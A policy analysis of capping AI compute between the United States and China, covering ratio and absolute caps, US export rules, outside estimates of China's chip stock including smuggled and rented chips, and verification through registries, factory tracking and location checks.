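This example assumes a world stock of 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. If those shares applied to the whole stock, the United States would have 10.8 million, China 1.5 million and everyone else 2.7 million. The table shows the most compute China could hold under three caps, each starting at its present level. In the middle column, every other country's stock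 grows 2.5-fold a year. In the last column, the American stock stops growing while third countries' stocks keep growing at that rate.

| Cap on China | January 2026 | January 2029, all others grow | January 2029, US stock frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million H100-equivalents | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| 10 per cent of the world total | 1.5 million | 23.4 million | 5.9 million |
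| 1 for every 7.2 American | 1.5 million | 23.4 million | 1.5 million |

If the absolute cap bound China alone, its share would fall from 10 per cent to 0.7 per cent in three years. If the cap bound both states, China would catch up with the United States. With a limit of 20 million each, at current growth, the United States would reach the cap in about eight months and China in just under three years. American negotiators would surely notice that accepting a common cap means accepting eventual parity.

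Share caps preserve the order of the two states but don't limit their total compute. If someone could build a dangerous system with 50 million H100-equivalents, neither the 10 per cent cap nor the ratio would prevent either state from acquiring that many. The ratio does determine how long the larger state would be the only one with that much compute. When both stocks grow g-fold a year and one is R times the other, the smaller stock reaches any given level ln R / ln g years after the larger. If g is 2.5, the lag is 26 months when R is 7.2 and nine months when R is 2.

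By the same formula, slowing AI growth without narrowing the ratio lengthens the time the leader spends alone beyond the danger level. If a treaty reduced growth on both sides to 1.5-fold a year and left the ratio at 7.2, that period would last almost five years, and the weaker side might well prefer faster growth. A treaty that slows growth would therefore need to narrow the ratio as well, or set an absolute cap below the level that worries both sides.

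### How one side can move a ratio

Under a ratio cap, a state can change its rival's limit by changing its own stock. Suppose China may hold a tenth of what the United States holds. Broadcom, which makes AI chips for Google, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in one quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If all of them went to American data centres, China could lawfully add 200,000. The United States could tighten the limit again by retiring old chips. If chips were counted by location, American companies could also hold the limit down by building their next data centres in Canada, and they would lose very little.

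A cap set as a mutual ratio lets the two sides take turns increasing their compute without either breaking the cap. If each may hold up to 1.25 times what the other holds, and both start with 10 million, one can go to 12.5 million, the other can then go to 15.6 million, and after ten such moves the leader has about 93 million. Requiring exact parity prevents this escalation, but then any purchase breaks the cap unless both sides buy at the same time. A fire in one country's largest data centre would also put the other country over its limit.

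Drafters can deal with most of this by tying the ratio to figures that both sides declare on set dates, and by adding a grace period and an absolute ceiling. The dates matter more than they would for weapons whose stocks grow more slowly. When the American stock of compute grows 2.5-fold a year, an allowance of 10 per cent of last year's figure is only 4 per cent of this year's. With quarterly figures, the allowance would fall only to about 8 per cent of the current stock before the next update.

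### Limits that the United States has written for others

All of the existing rules and proposals come from the United States. They restrict other countries, or companies that sell to them, and none caps how much compute the United States itself may have. They still show how drafters have handled the formula.

The most elaborate cap was the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, a week before it left office. It divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen countries could buy advanced AI chips freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none, and every country in between had an allowance. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) gives the standard allowance as 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. A country could double its allowance by aligning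 its export controls with America's.

Each middle-tier country's three-year allowance was an absolute cap on chip imports rather than holdings, and it would have become outdated quickly. It equalled half the capacity of the largest AI data centre in September 2024, which was about 100,000 H100-equivalents. By June 2025 the largest had a capacity of 300,000, and the record has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. The allowance also ignored chips below the export threshold, so a million H20s would not have counted, though they have three times the processing power of the whole allowance.

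Large companies could sell computing in these countries without using up the allowance if they met a second set of limits. According to Goujon and colleagues, a company with the necessary approval had to keep at least 75 per cent of its advanced compute in first-tier countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country, and a company based in the United States had to keep at least half there. A cloud company with a million H100-equivalents could put 70,000 in, say, Saudi Arabia, which is more than the country's standard allowance, and four such companies could put 280,000 there. Approved companies from the middle tier instead had a limit per country that rose from about 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027.

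Companies never had to comply with these requirements. The main ones were due to begin on 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration announced days earlier that it was withdrawing the rule. The rule's location shares remain the clearest example of an official share cap on compute, although they applied to companies and were meant to keep most of the world's compute in America and its close partners.

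### The 50 per cent rule

In January 2026 the United States began to allow some advanced chips into China under a limit tied to American shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as the H200. To get a licence, an exporter must show that its total shipments of that product to China and Macau will not exceed 50 per cent of its shipments to American customers for use in the United States. The rule's introduction states the limit in shipments and its legal text states it in TPP, which are equivalent for identical chips. Shipments count from the product's launch to the application date, so American sales from 2024 still add to the allowance.

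Analysts have drawn very different totals from this sentence. In *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, start from an estimate that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s. They assume that 85 per cent of these, or 1.7 million, went to American customers. Half of that is 850,000, and AMD's comparable chip brings the limit to about 890,000 H200-equivalents. They assume here that officials will license only the two chips on which they collect a 25 per cent fee. If officials licensed every chip that meets the thresholds, including the H100, Egan and Sanders calculate that China could buy 2.3 million.

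The total also depends on the date. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, starts with CNAS's figure and projects that American purchases will raise it by about 150,000 a quarter before it levels off, bringing it to 1.5 million after a year. Egan and Sanders expect little increase, because American buyers have moved on to better chips. Some of the data are also guesses. If American customers had bought 75 per cent of the chips rather than 85, the basic limit would fall from 890,000 to about 790,000.

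If the rule is read as a cap on China's compute, its larger problem is that it sets no overall limit. Each product has its own allowance, and Chinese production doesn't count. If officials later made a more powerful chip eligible, China could buy half as many of those too. In the worked example, adding 890,000 H100-equivalents to China's 1.5 million would cut the American lead from 7.2:1 to 4.5:1. As CNAS notes, that effect would fade if the American stock kept growing and the exports stopped there. The effect would persist if each new generation of chips were exported on the same terms.

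CNAS also describes the rule as a statement of current policy, which the administration can change at any time. A limit on sales does not determine what China receives. For example, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong still needed Beijing's permission.

### Proposals to cap China's total

In August 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives committee on China, proposed a true ratio cap. In a letter to the commerce secretary (Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), he asked for China's aggregate compute to be limited to 10 per cent of America's, counting both the chips China makes and those it imports. He criticised earlier controls for assessing chips individually, a weakness the H20 chip had exposed, and warned of "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips".

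Moolenaar also wanted an "ever-widening gap" between the two countries. A fixed ratio widens the gap only in absolute terms. If America's stock grew from 10.8 million to 27 million in a year and China's stayed at exactly 10 per cent of that, the gap would grow from 9.7 million to 24.3 million, but the United States would still have ten times as much.

In April 2026 Moolenaar introduced the SCALE Act, a bill that ties exports mainly to the performance of each chip. American companies could sell an adversary chips up to 110 per cent as powerful as those it already makes in large enough numbers to meet at least a quarter of its annual demand. But the bill also keeps a limit on the total and makes it stricter. According to the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026), officials would presume against a licence if the exports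 would take adversaries' AI hardware above 5 per cent of America's.

Published estimates suggest that China is well past that already. Epoch AI's compute shares imply that China has about 14 per cent of America's total. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one, which is 11 per cent, and Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Nobody outside China knows its stock with much confidence, but the presumption against exports would apply from the first day on any of these figures, and the 110 per cent rule would matter only when officials chose to override that presumption.

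Phillips-Robins and Tan want to leave more room for trade. In AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), they define a country's compute as its stock of chips weighted by effectiveness, the same sum as C_i. They estimate the present ratio at between nine and twelve to one and would aim for eight or nine to one. In their worked example, moving from ten to one to eight to one would let China add about 270,000 H100-equivalents. They would also match the quality of exported chips to what Chinese companies can make in commercial quantities, so a single impressive prototype would not raise the limit.

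Phillips-Robins and Tan object to Moolenaar's version mainly because it relies on a yearly estimate from intelligence agencies. An error would affect a year's decisions to approve or block orders, and chips sold by mistake would stay in use for years afterwards. They accept that some error is unavoidable and ask officials to decide which error would be worse. A government that mainly fears Chinese progress should choose a higher ratio than the one it wants, and one that mainly fears lost sales should choose a lower one.

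None of these proposals can hold China to the ratio. The United States can refuse to sell chips, but it can't stop Chinese factories from making them. CNAS averages two estimates to put Chinese production at about 390,000 H200-equivalents in 2026. That would use up more than a third of a 1.08 million cap in a year. If domestic production took China past the limit, Washington would have no exports left to cut. Only an agreement could bind China to the ratio, and China would expect a limit on the United States in return.

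### What ratio both rivals could accept

A mutual agreement would set an upper and a lower limit on the ratio of US to Chinese compute. The United States would promise not to exceed the upper limit, and China would promise not to let the ratio fall below the lower one. The simplest version keeps the ratio where it is, at seven, nine or ten to one.

A strong argument for freezing the ratio between the two sides' compute is that it guards against the large shift in power that, in bargaining theory, leads to preventive war. Neither side would have to destroy chips or hand any over, and the United States would keep its lead in compute, which it has good reason to value. Parrack argues that as AI improves, compute increasingly translates into speed and manpower, because a country with more of it can run more AI researchers and experiments in parallel, and more AI workers across the economy and,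 if necessary, the military.

China would also gain something from a frozen ratio, which would stop the American share of compute from rising further relative to its own. The American share has been rising, since 何 reports that the United States acquired 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, compared with 72 per cent since 2022. Unequal limits have a precedent in 1922, when Japan accepted fewer battleships than Britain and the United States.

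The status quo would leave China exposed to the danger that a cap is supposed to prevent. At a chip ratio of 7.2 to one and current growth, the United States would reach any dangerous level about two years before China. If AI power jumps at some threshold, even a constant ratio of chips could produce a sudden change in power, to China's disadvantage.

The American proposals all start from an American lead, so the case for parity has to be inferred from the theory. If both states had equal stocks of compute and equally good software, neither would reach a threshold first, and each would lose as much as the other by delaying a breach. Equality is also easier to defend in public than any particular multiple, since a Chinese leader could hardly explain why seven to one was fair but eight to one was not.

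Parity would be hard to reach. If the United States stopped adding chips and China's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the two stocks would be equal after about 26 months. China's own factories cannot currently support that growth. At 390,000 chips a year, they would take 24 years to make up the difference of 9.3 million, or about four years if production grew 2.5-fold annually. The alternative is for the United States to sell China millions of chips or scrap most of its own. Either way, the United States would become the declining state, which the theory predicts would have a motive to act early. Even then, China might not regard the result as equal, because American allies hold much of the remaining compute and American companies own many of the data centres in allied countries.

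An intermediate cap might be easier to reach. It could limit each state to half of the world's compute, roughly the most a state could hold while the others together could still match it. The United States now holds more than half. If it paused its growth while everyone else grew 2.5-fold a year, it would fall below half in about twelve months and still have around 2.8 times China's compute. The parties could also agree to lower the permitted ratio a little each year, so that no single year's shift was large enough to fight over. All of this is inference, and the schedule assumes that both governments would keep to it when they reached the later, more painful steps.

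Expectations may be a bigger obstacle than fairness, because a government that believes the ratio will shift in its favor has little reason to freeze it. American officials can point to their country's growing share of new chips. China's treatment of the H200 suggests that it is betting on its own industry. In CNAS's analysis, Beijing's vague restrictions on the chip sustain demand for domestic producers such as Huawei and let Beijing shut out American chips altogether once it no longer needs them.

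## Estimating a rival's compute from outside

China publishes no inventory of its AI chips, so outsiders estimate its compute from company accounts, customs records, satellite images and court cases. A ratio cap would be of little use if these estimates were badly wrong. China is a good test of how much one state can learn about another's compute without its help, because so many analysts have tried to count China's chips.

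### Owned, located or used

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5 to 15 per cent, largely because analysts count different chips. The lowest estimates count the chips Chinese companies own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns each chip to its owner, wherever the chip is, and excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that Chinese companies had legally bought or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million, a quarter of the world's total, so the total was then about 20 million. The 15 million reported in January 2026 was an earlier count. On this basis China's share is about 6 per cent, though rounding in these figures could put it nearer 5.

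The customs-based estimate of about 10 per cent probably includes many smuggled chips, because selling them is legal inside China and importers there have less reason to hide them.

The highest figure comes from a list of known large clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put 15 per cent of their total performance in China and about 75 per cent in the United States as of April 2025. Another year of rapid American building has followed, and such a list covers only the sites that researchers find. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat similar data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China reveals little about its computing infrastructure.

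None of these counts properly accounts for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which the analyst Aqib Zakaria wrote in early 2026, puts those chips at roughly a million H100-equivalents. When all the figures are compared against the same world stock, most of the disagreement comes from differing definitions.

| What counts as China's | H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million |
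|---|---|---|
| Chips legally bought or made in China | 1.2 million | 6 per cent |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 1.9 million | 9 per cent |
| The same, plus chips rented abroad | 2.9 million | 14 per cent |

One of the largest clusters serving a Chinese company is in Johor, Malaysia, where the American firm Oracle provides computing to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Those chips could be counted as American, Malaysian or Chinese, depending on the rule. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) found similar splits throughout the industry. For example, Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Liu and Turobov add that neither a company's headquarters nor an activity's location is enough to establish government control.

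The location of chips is probably the best guide to breakout time, since a government can seize chips on its own soil, while a foreign host can cut off a tenant in a day. To judge what a country's companies can do this year, it is better to count the chips they use, wherever those are. A treaty could count chips by location and add those rented abroad at a reduced weight, but the parties would then have to estimate both.

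### Sales and company accounts

Most estimates start with a chip designer's revenue from AI chips. Analysts divide it by an average price to get the number of chips, then allocate the chips among buyers. Nvidia has said, for example, that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half among Microsoft, Amazon and the others by comparing analysts' estimates with each company's capital spending. Nvidia's wording makes this harder, because its category of large cloud customers seems to include Meta in some quarters but not in others.

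China's legal purchases are easier to count, since nearly all of Nvidia's A800s, H800s and H20s went there. Zakaria estimates that legal imports total about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 395,000 to 570,000. Some 1.5 million H20s account for about half of that total. The A100 is the main source of uncertainty because Nvidia sold it all over the world before the first controls.

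Accounts also don't show when chips start work. A chip designer records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, and the chips can take months more to reach a data centre and begin running. Accounts don't show where a chip goes after its first sale either, so Nvidia's revenue includes the smuggled chips as sales to other buyers.

Estimates of China's own production are much rougher. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because Huawei could package stockpiled dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside a chip) from Taiwan as well as new Chinese ones. ChinaTalk equates one Ascend 910C, then Huawei's best chip, to about 0.77 of an H100. If all the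 chips were 910Cs, the two estimates would be 150,000 and 610,000 H100-equivalents, and the difference would equal everything China has legally bought from Nvidia and AMD.

Zakaria attributes about 700,000 H100-equivalents to Huawei over several years and 200,000 to smaller Chinese makers such as Alibaba's chip unit. The 1.2 million figure seems to leave out most of the smaller makers, since legal imports and Huawei's chips already add up to 1.16 million. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest designers, which noticeably affects a total for China but has little effect on a world total. Outsiders also don't know whether Chinese chips reach their advertised speeds.

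### Customs records

Trade statistics should capture chips that are resold across borders, since each crossing leaves a record, but customs codes are too broad to isolate AI chips. Nvidia classifies its AI servers under a general heading for computers and its accelerators under another for computer parts. The market researcher TrendForce (2025) notes that the codes alone cannot clearly separate an AI server from a basic laptop.

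Chips also travel inside other products. In 2023 the United States reported only 3 per cent of the world's chip imports by value. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that these imports and American production together account for only half of the chips the country consumed. Smugglers also misdeclare shipments. In October 2026 Malaysian officials stopped a $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips that was travelling between two Asian countries and had been declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

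Analysts can get around some of this by comparing two countries' records of the same trade. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the missing $3.2 billion were all AI servers, priced as in the largest American smuggling case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The mismatch could also have innocent causes, such as goods that pass through a port without entering the local statistics, and Juniewicz describes it only as consistent with smuggling.

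Tracing individual shipments uncovers much less. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, less than half a per cent of the Malaysian mismatch. C4ADS also used Chinese government records to identify another 56 chips that universities and research institutes had bought. Searches like these are good for finding routes and buyers, but C4ADS considers its totals almost certainly too low.

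### Buildings, cooling and power

A large data centre is hard to hide from a satellite. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so analysts can estimate a site's power from the size and number of its cooling units, then divide by the power each chip needs to estimate the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) applies this method to a site in Inner Mongolia and adds company statements and evidence about which chips were available. It estimates 170 megawatts for the computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

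The estimate depends heavily on which chips are inside. At Horinger, which probably contains Huawei's Ascend chips, each H100-equivalent takes about 2.1 kilowatts. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws roughly 130 kilowatts and does the work of about 180 H100s, so if the site used those racks, its 170 megawatts could run some 235,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst who saw only the cooling units could therefore be wrong by a factor of almost three. Cooling equipment also shows how much hardware a building could support, which may be more than it contains.

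The other weakness is incomplete coverage, since Epoch AI's directory of large data centres still accounts for a minority of the world's AI compute. China would need about 23 sites the size of Horinger to hold 1.9 million H100-equivalents, but many of its chips are probably in much smaller groups. One Chinese seller of smuggled chips told the New York Times that customers ordered 200 or 300 at a time, few enough to fit in an ordinary server room. Satellite monitoring works best for the very large clusters that developers use to train the most advanced systems. That might be enough for a treaty about dangerous training runs, but a cap on total compute also has to cover the chips in server rooms.

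### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates, with 90 per cent confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The range combines two separate calculations. Smugglers would have supplied about a third of the compute in China at the median, and more than half at the top of the range.

One method tracks chips as they leave legal supply chains. Indictments and press investigations describe about 157,000 missing or diverted chips, with the combined computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for nearly 90 per cent of that compute. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. In the other, the Singaporean company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's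 sites.

Epoch AI then lowers the total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central estimate is that investigators detect a quarter of all diversion, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 per cent. That estimate is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not closely resemble chip smuggling. The calculation gives a median of 530,000.

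The other calculation starts from the grey market in China, where reporters have found dozens of sellers. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). It then adds an estimate for buyers who arrange their own imports, and arrives at a median of 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The two medians are fairly close, which is somewhat reassuring, but both calculations rely on press reports and may count some of the same chips. Epoch AI combines them by averaging random draws from each, which it acknowledges narrows the final range. The true uncertainty may therefore be wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

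A single discovery can also change the estimates substantially. Zakaria's median for smuggling in 2025 was 240,000 H100-equivalents until news of the Supermicro case raised it to 312,000. His total for all years is 452,000. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a similar figure of over 450,000, but it counts smuggled chips, many of them faster than an H100. Epoch AI's own median is 466,000 chips, equal to 663,000 H100s.

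More recent evidence points towards the upper part of the range. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Assuming that figure refers to the power their servers draw, the chips would amount to roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents if they were all H100s, or 2 million if they were all Blackwells. Some of the chips probably arrived in 2026, after the period Epoch AI covers.

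### Chips rented abroad

Rented compute is even harder to estimate, because most of it has been legal and so does not show up in prosecution records. Zakaria's median estimate is 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. He added up guesses for the clusters that Chinese companies are known to use in Southeast Asia, America, Europe and elsewhere in Asia, then scaled up the total to account for clusters nobody has found. None of the four big American cloud companies would tell him how much of their compute served Chinese firms.

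Even the American government may not know how much compute Chinese firms have access to. In August 2026, its export control agency was still mapping how they rent Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That seems too optimistic from an American point of view, because the heavy data traffic in a training run stays inside the data centre, and an engineer in Beijing can wait a fraction of a second for a result from Johor.

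The amounts could also change quickly. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report from October 2026, reports a forecast that China's remote access would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. In November the United States began to restrict such rentals. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strictly enforcing limits on rentals and smuggling, and ending H200 exports, would widen the American lead over all the compute available to Chinese firms from 6:1 to 12:1 in 2027. Without these measures, the three channels would supply about half of China's compute that year. Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of the current total.

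### Working back from workloads

An analyst can also estimate how many chips China would need for the work its AI systems do. Nick Corvino tried this in a companion article for ChinaTalk without seeing Zakaria's result. He estimated that demand from uses such as chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and surveillance would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Since chips that serve users are busy only about 55 per cent of the time, China would need 431,000 of them. Corvino added 128,000 for training, for a total of about 558,000. He then assumed that only 20 per cent of China's fleet is at work at any moment, which implies a fleet of 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

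Zakaria's total, including rented chips, was also 2.8 million. This agreement is only limited evidence for the figure, because Corvino's estimate depends on the assumption that a fifth of the fleet is at work. If a tenth is at work, the estimate becomes 5.6 million, and if three tenths are, it becomes 1.9 million. The calculation also seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips waiting for work, so a rate for busy chips should apply to a smaller number. Averaged over the year, Corvino's figures imply about 271,000 busy chips, with 237,000 serving users and 34,000 training models. Dividing 271,000 by 20 per cent gives a fleet of about 1.4 million.

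The method also misses any use the analyst doesn't think of, and Corvino has least confidence in his figures for surveillance and military work, the uses a rival would most want to know about. Workload estimates may be more helpful for catching large errors. If a country declared a million chips and its companies visibly did the work of three million, inspectors would know something was missing.

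One figure may come from the Chinese government itself. A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to an official speech that put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (1.59 × 10^21 operations a second) at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s, well within the outside estimates, if the speaker meant 16-bit operations, but only 800,000 if the speaker meant 8-bit. A declared figure is therefore of little use until both sides agree on the unit.

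### Testing a 10 per cent cap

Suppose China had agreed to cap its compute at a tenth of America's, the ratio Moolenaar proposed, with chips counted by where they are located. A rough test could put the American stock at 72 per cent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, or 14.4 million. China's 1.2 million legal and home-made chips would be about 8 per cent of that, which is under the cap. Adding smuggled chips raises the share to 10, 13 or 19 per cent, depending on which of Epoch AI's estimates is used.

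However, the quick test mixes dates. The 20 million figure is for the end of 2025, while the 72 per cent covers sales since 2022, including the first half of 2026, when the United States took 78 per cent of new compute. If the 72 per cent runs to the middle of 2026, and the world's stock grew 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI reports, the American share at the end of 2025 was about 68 per cent, or 13.7 million.

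| Smuggled chips included | China's total | Share of US compute, mixed dates | Share of US compute, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 8 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Low estimate, 290,000 | 1.5 million | 10 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Median, 660,000 | 1.9 million | 13 per cent | 14 per cent |
| High estimate, 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 19 per cent | 20 per cent |

Counting by owner barely changes the result. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Together with xAI, they held about 14.9 million chips, and China's total was 8 to 19 per cent of that number. Including smaller American owners would lower the percentage a little further.

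Comparing totals from different dates can cause a larger error. On the same assumptions, the American stock reached about 23 million by the middle of 2026. A negotiator who compared that with China's median total from six months earlier would put China at 8 per cent of the American stock and conclude that it was complying, when the figure for a common date was 14 per cent.

China was therefore probably over the line at the end of 2025, but an accusation would be hard to prove. If smuggling was at the low estimate and Chinese factories' output was at the bottom of Zakaria's range, 340,000 H100-equivalents below his central figure, China would have had about 8 per cent of American compute. If the treaty also counted rented chips, the median total would rise to between 18 and 27 per cent, and the parties would have to argue over who was using which data centres in Malaysia.

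### The margin of error

The size of these errors determines how a treaty could use outside estimates. Uncertainty about smuggling alone means that the true figure could be 20 per cent lower or 50 per cent higher than the median estimate of 1.9 million. If errors stay in that proportion, the United States would need an estimate below 6.6 per cent to be about 95 per cent confident that China is under a 10 per cent cap, and one above 12.5 per cent to be equally confident of a breach. Between those figures, China could nearly double its compute relative to America's without giving the United States firm grounds to trust it or to complain.

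The doubtful zone is wider if rented chips count too. ChinaTalk puts the total at 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, so the zone would run from about 6 to 16 per cent.

The parties could allow for this uncertainty by setting the cap well below the level they fear. If 10 per cent is the danger level and China could have half as much compute again as its rival believes, the limit on estimated compute would have to be about 6.6 per cent. China would then have to give up a third of what it could otherwise hold, because of uncertainty that it could remove itself. Without such a margin, hidden chips on that scale would shorten the warning time by about seven months if China's stock doubled every year.

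Beijing would need a smaller margin for the United States. Most American AI chips belong to a few listed companies that report their spending every quarter, and Nvidia tells investors roughly how much the biggest of them buy. Chinese analysts would still have to work out which of those chips are in America, but they would have no large illegal trade to estimate. Under a treaty with equal rules, most of the uncertainty would therefore be about China, so American negotiators would have more reason to ask for access.

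Outside estimates would probably get worse once a cap was in force. At present, sellers in China offer restricted chips fairly openly, Chinese customs officers record the servers that Malaysia does not, and Chinese chipmakers disclose their sales when they prepare to go public. A government that agreed to a cap but meant to exceed it could stop all of this. Analysts could still estimate imported chips reasonably well from foreign companies' accounts, and very large sites from satellite images. Inspectors and chip registries would have to cover Huawei's production and the thousands of small server rooms.

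## Verifying a cap through declarations and inspection

If a state under a cap cooperates, its rival no longer has to estimate the whole stock from outside. The state declares what it holds, and inspectors check the declaration for mistakes and lies, which is much easier because they can go to the listed addresses and count the chips.

The accounts also have to balance from year to year:

closing stock = opening stock + chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips scrapped

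Suppose a state starts the year with 2 million H100s, makes 300,000, imports 100,000, exports none and scraps 200,000. It should end with 2.2 million, so if inspectors find 2.15 million, 50,000 are unaccounted for. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts for uranium and plutonium. The weak point is the opening figure. If the state left half a million chips out of that figure, the accounts would still balance every year.

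Three technical surveys cover the checks in detail. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list dozens of measures and estimate how soon each could work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, used 18 expert interviews to test a design with six largely independent layers of verification. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals and examine how small a site can be before enforcement fails. All three deal mainly with limits on AI training and use, so applying them to a cap on total stock takes some inference.

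### Declaring the existing stock

Every chip owner would tell a central registry which chips it has and where they are, and would update the entry at each sale. Scher and Thiergart think determined governments could set up such a registry in under a year. They knew of no central record of the millions of chips already in use.

A government could unknowingly file a false declaration. Chinese buyers of smuggled chips, for example, have little reason to report them to anyone. A treaty could give owners a year to report such chips without penalty, though Washington would then have to forgive the smuggling.

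Sales records offer a partial check. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s in one country, they would be half of a two-million cap.

The registry would reveal how much compute each company has and where. Baker and colleagues consider this less sensitive than a declaration of what the chips are doing, which would include model weights and code. An adversary could use the addresses to pick targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that even location and capacity could reveal other strategic information.

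### Registering new chips at the factory

New chips are easier to register because few plants can make them. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan dominates the advanced packaging these chips need, and only three companies make their high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the plant and follow it through testing and packaging to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that such a system would be technically sufficient today, partly because the parties could halt production if tracking failed. They do not assess the legal and commercial obstacles.

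Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips, and suggest that owners of small quantities might be exempt. That exemption makes sense for a rule against large training runs, but it would be a serious loophole under a cap on total stock, because 5,000 owners with 99 chips each would hold almost half a million.

For an agreement between the United States and China, the most valuable inspections would be at the plants that make Huawei's chips. Outside estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four, and inspectors at the factory could determine the actual figure. They would also learn what fraction of the chips were defective, which would show Washington how well its controls on chipmaking equipment were working. A dishonest operator could write off good chips as defective and divert them, so inspectors would need to see the rejects destroyed. Secret plants are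 a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think that factories able to make frontier AI chips are too large and complex to build covertly.

### Confirming where chips are

A chip can help prove its location by answering signals from servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. Adding a delay only makes a chip look farther away than it is. The verifier learns the chip's rough position but not what the chip is computing.

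The location check fails if someone extracts the private key, the secret number the chip uses to sign its replies. A cheap computer in Malaysia could then send replies that appear to come from a chip in China. H100s have such keys, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys would withstand an attack by a major state that possessed the chip. They estimate that secure location checks are two to four years away. The chips may also need an internet connection, which a military data centre might refuse to provide.

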